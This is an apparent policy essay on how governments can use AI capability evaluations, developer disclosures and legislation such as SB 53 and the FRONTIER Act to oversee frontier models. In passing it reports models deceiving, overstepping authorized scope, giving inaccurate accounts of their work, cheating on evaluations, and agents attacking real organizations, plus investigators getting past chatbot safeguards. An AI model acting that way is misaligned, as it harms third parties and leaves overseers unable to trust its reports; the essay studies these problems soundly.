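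Similar scores can also lead to different decisions. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Benchmark scores alone therefore didn't determine what either company did. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, since the safeguards on GPT-5.5 may have worked or attackers may have been slow.

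### Why a success proves more than a failure

Capability results can still be useful to governments without better methods, because the weaknesses of a test mostly affect negative results. If a model completes a dangerous task, it can do at least that much, however crude the test. But when a model fails, the reason may be a small budget, a poor harness, a refusal, bad luck or a real lack of ability.

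AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first scouting to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

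The model failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the office systems that come before the equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* justified that caution within weeks. It reports that in May a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate attack in 6 of 10.

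With so few attempts, the rise from three completions to six could be luck. The three completions of Cooling Tower don't have this problem, because a single genuine success shows that an attack is possible. The test can't establish whether the April version would also have succeeded with more attempts.

Some arithmetic shows how little a short run of failures proves. Suppose a model would complete an attack in 1 percent of independent attempts:

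chance that ten attempts all fail = 0.99^10 ≈ 90 percent

chance of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

Testers who stopped after ten attempts would probably report that the model couldn't do the task, even though an attacker who made a hundred attempts would probably succeed. To rule out a 1 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 30 billion tokens, and the result would apply to only one harness and one task.

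The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, got useful results from a much cruder test. In spring 2026 its investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help with an attack. MeriTalk reports that they got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from all four, with less than 12 hours of testing on each. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms, but this doesn't weaken the finding that investigators could get past each one's safeguards.

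The argument holds only if the success is genuine, which can be hard to establish, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a genuine success proves only that the model can do the test task, not the real task it stands in for. AISI's test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended company's network.

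### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The same reasoning applies to what a model tends to do. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and how it reported its work.

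Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and the risk of unauthorized actions. The same change may have caused both the problem and an improvement that customers would have liked.

OpenAI's announcement is fairly credible, because a company doesn't usually invent faults that stop it from launching a product. Even a crude test could reveal the problem, since the model only had to misbehave during it. A result showing no faults would have deserved much less trust. OpenAI's scope test had given the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, a perfect score earlier that month, but AISI's simulations, published the same day as the news about GPT-6.1, were less favorable.

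These accounts omit how often the model misbehaved, on which tests, and what standard it had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than the model already on sale or whether OpenAI had started testing more carefully. If OpenAI changed the model and released it later, outsiders would need those details to compare the two versions.

### What a developer can report about its tests

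The developer can take most of those details from its files.

| Fact | What an official can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Which tests the developer ran | Which dangers nobody tested for |
| When | Whether results arrived before the decision to release |
| Who ran them | Whether the testers could publish a bad result |
| Attempts, hours and token budget | Whether a failure means much |
| Version of the model | Whether customers use the same one |
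| Safeguards switched off | Whether the test measured the model or its filters |
| Rule for cheating, and who read the transcripts | Whether another rule would change the score |

An outside evaluator has its own record of many of these facts, so an official can compare the two accounts. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluator can disclose. METR had access to the final version and to one without safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. It also says readers shouldn't mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

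Facts of this kind can be informative before there are results. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could really do. During the exercise, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. An official who had seen those two settings on a form beforehand could have asked what would keep the agents inside the simulated networks.

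Under the EU's code of practice, a company already has to send the AI Office a model report before it puts one of the most advanced models on the market. The report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and how they scored the results. It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but five samples can easily miss cheating. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs. At that rate, five random runs would contain no attempt about half of the time. The public may see only a summary of the report.

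Kodama and Chen explain that the code also calls for independent evaluators and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. The company in the invented example plans to release its model on August 2, 2027, so evaluators would need access by about July 5. If the company kept adjusting the model until July 26, they would spend three of their four weeks on a version that customers never used. A report that gave only the length of access would not show this. The developer can skip outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, a judgment that may depend on tests.

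Outsiders can check whether developers publish results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model. Nine of the models had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, though the companies may have run tests privately.

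The 3.6 percent figure is easy to misread because the total goes back five years and presumably includes many small models and minor updates that posed little danger. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, which have published safety reports for some of their major models. Its more informative finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Anyone can check that claim in the companies' publications, but it doesn't show that the models are more dangerous than American ones.

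### How quickly testing could improve

*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, described the measurement of AI safety in 2024 as still relatively immature. One can reasonably argue that it is maturing fast. ARC Prize was publishing scores from a second harness within about five weeks of OpenAI's complaint. AISI showed in March 2026 that tests with small token budgets understate what models can do, and within months it was testing models at several budgets.

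Evaluators are also starting to share methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the EU. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, how to elicit abilities, which settings and scoring rules to keep the same, and what to record. In June AISI released parts of the software and methods it had spent two years building, so new evaluators can build on existing work. It has since added a tool for following what an agent did in a long run, which should make it faster to catch cheating.

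Separate groups sometimes reach similar results. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The tasks and methods differ, so the agreement is some evidence that both groups are measuring something real. But AISI later found that its recent trend was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the agreement may partly result from the budgets the two groups chose.

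Tests also quickly become less useful as models improve. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks has only six that would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, even in the less favorable harness. The network's guidance leaves further work on AI agents for its next round, although agents caused most of this year's serious incidents.

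Reporting rules can probably improve fastest, because they only require evaluators to agree. A government could ask now for scores at several token budgets and under more than one rule for handling cheating. Establishing that a score predicts real harm will take longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models tested. Better software won't shorten that delay by much, because the slow part is watching people work in a laboratory.

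## Which information is most useful to governments, and when

Governments already have to decide which models to examine, which developers' model weights to help protect and whom to warn, so they can't wait for better tests. These decisions require different information at different times. The number of chips each company has may be enough to decide which one to visit, but it doesn't help a hospital defend its network.

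### Six kinds of information compared

The lead times below are for the invented model, which starts training on March 1, 2027, and is released to the public on August 2. The other ratings are rough judgments.

| Information | Lead time before release | Ease of checking | Decision it supports best | Danger if leaked | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 199 days for the planned total, 70 for the final one | Moderate | Which models to test first | Low | Slowly |
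| Training-run dates | 199 days | Hard for plans, easy afterwards | When to have testers ready | Moderate | Within weeks |
| Data centers | About 13 months | Easy for the site, hard for the tenant | Which companies could train a frontier model | Low for the site, high for the tenant | Over months |
| Security and incidents | 154 days for security, none for incidents | Moderate | Whether to help protect the weights | High | Within days for security, hardly ever for incidents |
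| Governance, staffing and internal use | 62 days for internal use | Moderate | Which developers to inspect closely | Low | Every quarter |
| Capability and risk results | 70 days at most | Hard | Whether to warn defenders or restrict the model | High for methods, low for scores | With each new version |

Data center construction gives governments the earliest notice of a training run because it has to happen before training can start. If the hypothetical developer's site took about eight months from land clearing to first chips, as Colossus 2 did, work began around July 2026. Under a rule like the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, officials would learn the planned dates and compute from a filing on January 15. The final compute total isn't available until reinforcement learning ends on May 24.

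Inspectors can check security from the day training starts, because there are weights to steal from then on. Governments can learn of an incident only after it happens, but that may still be before a release. The most important date in the governance records is June 1, when staff begin using the model. Testers can't start on the finished model before May 24, so they have at most eight days to test it before staff use it. They can test a copy saved earlier in training, but the finished model will probably perform better.

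Anyone with a satellite image can check that a data center exists, but establishing who rents it usually takes a contract. Compute is moderately easy to check because an inspector can calculate it from both the training logs and the cloud provider's bills, while outsiders can only estimate it. Planned dates are statements of intention and can't be confirmed until they arrive. For security, a tester can try to break in, and victims keep their own records of attacks, but nobody else has a record of a theft that the developer missed. Payrolls and meeting minutes support much of what a company reports about governance, though the company chooses who counts as safety staff. Capability results are the hardest to check because rerunning a test requires access to the unreleased model, and the test may be badly designed even if the scores match.

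A leaked compute total mostly helps competitors estimate costs. Leaked dates are somewhat worse, since traders could profit from news of a delay and thieves would learn when the weights will be finished. A spy can learn which building to target from a tenant's name, and how to get in from a description of an unrepaired fault. Safety staff numbers would embarrass a company more than endanger it, as long as the files don't name people with access to the weights. A capability score is fairly harmless by itself, but the transcript of a successful attack could serve as instructions.

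Security information goes out of date quickly because an engineer can change a network setting in an afternoon. Plans can slip too, as when Anthropic moved a run from November to January. Staff numbers and internal uses change steadily enough to justify quarterly reports, while a new building takes months. The compute used for a finished run stays the same unless the developer trains the model further. Capability results can go out of date even when the weights don't change, because better software around the model may let it do more. Incident records stay useful longest, since what an agent did in July remains evidence of what it could do.

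### Where to send testers

An agency needs only planned compute and dates to choose which models to test. A poor choice wastes a few weeks of staff time but doesn't stop any developer from selling its product.

Suppose an agency has one team, which needs four weeks per model, and three developers are about to finish training.

| Model | Training ends | Release | Testing ends, with access from the end of training | Testing ends, with access 30 days before release |
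|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | May 24 | August 2 | June 21 | July 31 |
| B | June 7 | August 9 | July 19 | August 28 |
| C | June 14 | August 23 | August 16 | September 25 |

The team finishes testing all three models before release if it has early access, but only model A if it gets access 30 days before release. Knowing the dates doesn't give the agency a right to early access, but if it learned of the clash in January, it could negotiate for early access or borrow a second team.

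If the agency can test only two models, it should usually start with the largest planned runs. That rule would miss a small model trained on a large one's outputs, so the agency should reserve some time for models below the compute threshold. It could choose these based on employees' tips or reports of unusually heavy post-training, or partly at random. The agency won't yet have test results for a new model, but results from the developer's previous model would also help.

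Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models are covered. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that developers should be able to predict, before a model's training ends, whether officials will review it. She proposes adding a public screen, based on compute or listed capabilities, to the classified tests. Export controls on encryption have worked this way for decades. The government published the key length that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

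### Whether to help protect the weights

A government can help a developer protect a model from theft by passing on intelligence about an attack, lending experts to test the developer's defenses, or paying for a guarded site. To decide whether to do any of this, officials need to know how much a thief would gain and how easily one could get in. Much of this information is in the developer's records, which show what the model cost to train, where the copies are, how many accounts can read them, and what intrusions the company has found. Intelligence agencies are more likely than the company to know whether a foreign service is planning a theft.

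It would be a mistake for governments to wait for a capability result, because a model's weights can be stolen before training ends. In the hypothetical example, the weights exist from March 1, but testing of the finished model can't begin until 84 days later. A thief who copied the unfinished weights in April could continue the training on other chips.

Officials can offer warnings and advice based on information about inputs alone, but expensive help is harder to justify on that basis. Defenses against a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service would be wasted on a model no better than one anyone can download, so a government should want a capability result before paying for such defenses.

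Compute is also a poor guide to how valuable a distilled model would be to a thief. Officials could instead ask the developer which unreleased models it guards most closely. The developer can answer without running a test, and it has a strong commercial reason to protect its most valuable models.

### Whether to warn cyber defenders

A warning to hospitals, banks and power companies is useful only if they can act on it. News that a developer had trained a very large model would give a hospital's network staff nothing to fix. They would need to know what kind of attack the model can carry out, against which software, and when people outside the developer will be able to use it. False alarms also do harm, because staff work overtime on them and may ignore the next warning.

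This decision therefore needs evidence of capability. A single genuine success is enough, since a success is stronger evidence than a failure. The evidence can also come from an incident, though only after someone has been harmed. When OpenAI found on July 20, 2026, that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, officials who knew the methods could have warned similar companies that day, without any benchmark score.

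Inputs can still help officials prepare. If officials know that a model will finish training on May 24, they can have tests and a list of people to call ready by then. But they would have nothing specific to tell those people until they had a test result.

A detailed warning can also help attackers. Executive Order 14409 partly addresses this by giving trusted partners early access to covered models so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had access but that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A small hospital would therefore have no obvious way to join.

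### The case for testing first

People who want testing first point out that governments care about what a model can do, and a test is the most direct way to find out. Two models trained with the same compute can have very different capabilities. A government that wants to restrict a particular product also needs evidence about that product.

The executive order gives most of this work to security agencies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop the classified tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Unlike private testers, these agencies can use secret knowledge of software weaknesses.

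BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in industry wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Public release may come later, so the government could have access more than 30 days before the public.

OpenAI published its own plan on the day Trump signed the order. Khan (2026) reproduces it with comments in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organization. OpenAI wants compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release, once the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the staff and expertise to do it. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer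 would have to publish the findings and its response.

OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. With a 30-day limit, two of the three models in the example above would go on sale before the team had finished. Khan rightly objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. She also accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to let a single official block a company's release.

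Anthropic proposed a stronger government role eight days later, in a framework published alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Khan, the framework would set up testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would let the government stop a dangerous product, but errors in the tests would have more serious consequences, because they could keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one the government's approval.

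Neither company wants tests alone. OpenAI's plan, for example, also includes published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

### The case for disclosure with outside checks

California has so far prioritized disclosure. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 followed.

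The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and others, starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. Singer and his colleagues also expect many governments to want proof of proper testing before a model is released. They differ from Anthropic and OpenAI mainly over how much a government should require before good tests exist.

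They also identify choices California still has to make, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices will largely determine whether the reports are usable. An inspector can check whether a company follows its framework only if the framework makes specific commitments.

California may be slow to correct its choices. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. If the compute threshold stops covering the models that matter, lawmakers would have to pass a new bill to change it.

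### How the FRONTIER Act combines them

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, combines published frameworks, audits and licensed outside judges. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, with each higher tier taking on the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
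|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework, hire a compliance auditor, register, report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Same test, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its protections are adequate |

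The verifiers would have the hardest job, because they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. No established method exists for this. The bill would require each license applicant to propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether they were adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if changes in technology made the methods obsolete.

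The simpler reports would come first. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up incident reporting and write the rules for verifiers. Large developers would have a year to publish frameworks, register and hire compliance auditors. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one, and the verifier could take another six months to report. Even if the first license were issued on the same day as the rules, the government might wait two years after enactment for its first judgment of adequacy.

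The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The written finding would have to state its factual basis. An incident or a capability result could provide that basis, but compute figures alone probably couldn't.

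Under the US House of Representatives text of the bill, however, a large developer's registration gives its names, addresses, owners and contacts but no planned training runs, chips or sites. A developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release, so officials might learn about the model when the public does, unless it appeared earlier in a summary of risks from internal use. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to submit a quarterly list of planned runs, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

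### What lawmakers can require now

Khan's main argument is about the order in which Congress should act. Several duties that look independent in OpenAI's plan depend on unfinished work, which Khan expects to take years. Evaluations of loss of control, or of AI systems' progress in improving themselves, need agreed measurements, and audits need common standards and qualified auditors.

Transparency rules could start much sooner. She calls them the "most build-ready item" because Congress could copy from the companies' published frameworks, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Congress could also model whistleblower protections on SB 53 and on the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, which it passed after financial scandals.

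Khan's biggest worry is that Congress could cancel state laws before a federal replacement is working. If a new federal law immediately removed the duties SB 53 already imposes but gave companies a year to publish frameworks, developers could spend that year with no binding framework.

Her argument about the order seems right, but a template standardizes only the form of a report. Suppose two developers fill in the same page on biological risk, but one ran ten attempts and the other a thousand, with different tools. The matching pages would make their results look more comparable than they are. The parts of a transparency report that could be useful right away are those a company can take from its records, such as the version tested, the dates, the number of attempts and who ran them.

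Khan also recognizes that companies could hide a lot under "appropriate redactions". She wants lawmakers to specify the contents, the schedule and where to file, and to require companies to give a regulator an unredacted copy. Someone would also have to settle disputes about redactions. The FRONTIER Act does some of this. If officials thought a company had cut too much from a verifier's report, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the cuts.

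Even when facts can be taken from records, defining what must be reported can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Her example of an easy reform has a similar weakness, because OpenAI's plan protects employees who report "severe risk" but doesn't define the term.

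She may be too pessimistic about audits. Judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate needs methods that don't exist yet, but checking whether it ran the tests it promised mostly requires access and patience. Finding independent auditors is a separate problem. Khan suggests that government staff could assess the roughly five American frontier developers, so that auditors wouldn't depend on the companies for their fees.

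### The danger of false comfort

The main objection to relying on inputs is that they don't show how dangerous a model is. An official could receive an accurate report of a small training run at a well-guarded site and conclude that there was nothing to worry about. That conclusion could be badly wrong if the model had learned from a much larger model.

De Mooy adds that some risks come from many AI agents working together. Two models that each look harmless could do serious damage together if they had access to the right tools, and records of either model's training would not reveal this risk.

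Test results can also give false comfort, perhaps more than inputs such as chip counts do, because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities looks like evidence of safety. But the objection to inputs still stands, so officials need a rule for using them that accounts for their weakness.

A sensible rule would let governments use inputs to increase scrutiny but never to end it. They could send testers because a planned training run is large, but could not call a model safe because its run is small. The three decisions above can follow this rule, but existing laws often don't, because they automatically exempt models below a compute threshold from most duties. The European Commission can extend duties to a model below its threshold when it has other evidence of danger, but the official in charge of the FRONTIER Act's threshold could only raise it. The objection is therefore a good argument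 for changing this part of the bill.

Checking reported inputs takes less of the time officials could spend improving tests than it might seem, because the two jobs need different people. An accountant can compare a cloud bill with a training log, and a network engineer can check who has access to a server. Neither could design a test for biological risk, and people who can are much scarcer.

### Legal power to get reports

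Reports are useful to a government only if it can get them, and the status of the main measures in early December 2026 shows that much of the American reporting system still depends on companies' cooperation.

| Measure | Status | Can officials compel reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies signed it on September 29 | No |
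| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | In committee, Trahan reworking it | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | In committee | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in June, no sign of passage | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Yes |

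Trahan's office also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace, but that may change. On November 19 she released an outline that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though there was still no full text ten days later. This revision would largely remove the gap that worries Khan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

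Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but uncertainty about the scope and timing of any law.

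Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, wants Congress to pass it before then. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

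Officials already have some powers. De Mooy reports that the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). New committee chairs in Congress will also be able to issue subpoenas from January. These powers can uncover what happened in a particular case, but they are a poor way to get routine notice of upcoming training runs.

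The companies that signed the September accord have promised some new records. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December they agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but it is easy to check whether a company has met these dates, for example by confirming that it has an auditor under contract on January 1.

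### Staff, secrecy and penalties

The EU's AI Office has broad legal powers but only about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety. It sent safety questions to about ten companies in August. That leaves about four safety staff per company, even if they do nothing else. They can probably read the companies' answers but will struggle to test many models as well.

Money alone wouldn't quickly solve the equivalent problem in Washington. Khan estimates that an earlier draft of the House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks computing power would be less of a problem than hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and building secure computer systems for classified work. Many of those experts would come from the companies they would be assessing, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest.

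Companies will share more information if they trust officials to keep it confidential. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from Freedom of Information Act requests. But secrecy can also prevent anyone from checking the government's work. The administration finished its framework under Executive Order 14409 in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) but had still not published it in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). De Mooy suggests publishing at least the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, none of which would help an attacker.

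Penalties for false statements work best when the statements are about inputs, such as chips. A prosecutor can use a cloud bill to prove that a company lied about its chips. It's much harder to prove that a company lied when it called a risk acceptable, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so a false report that stayed up for 30 days could cost a developer $30 million. The bill's transparency section bans false statements by developers only in their public reports on new models. The ban doesn't cover incident reports or summaries of internal use, but a general federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government about something material.
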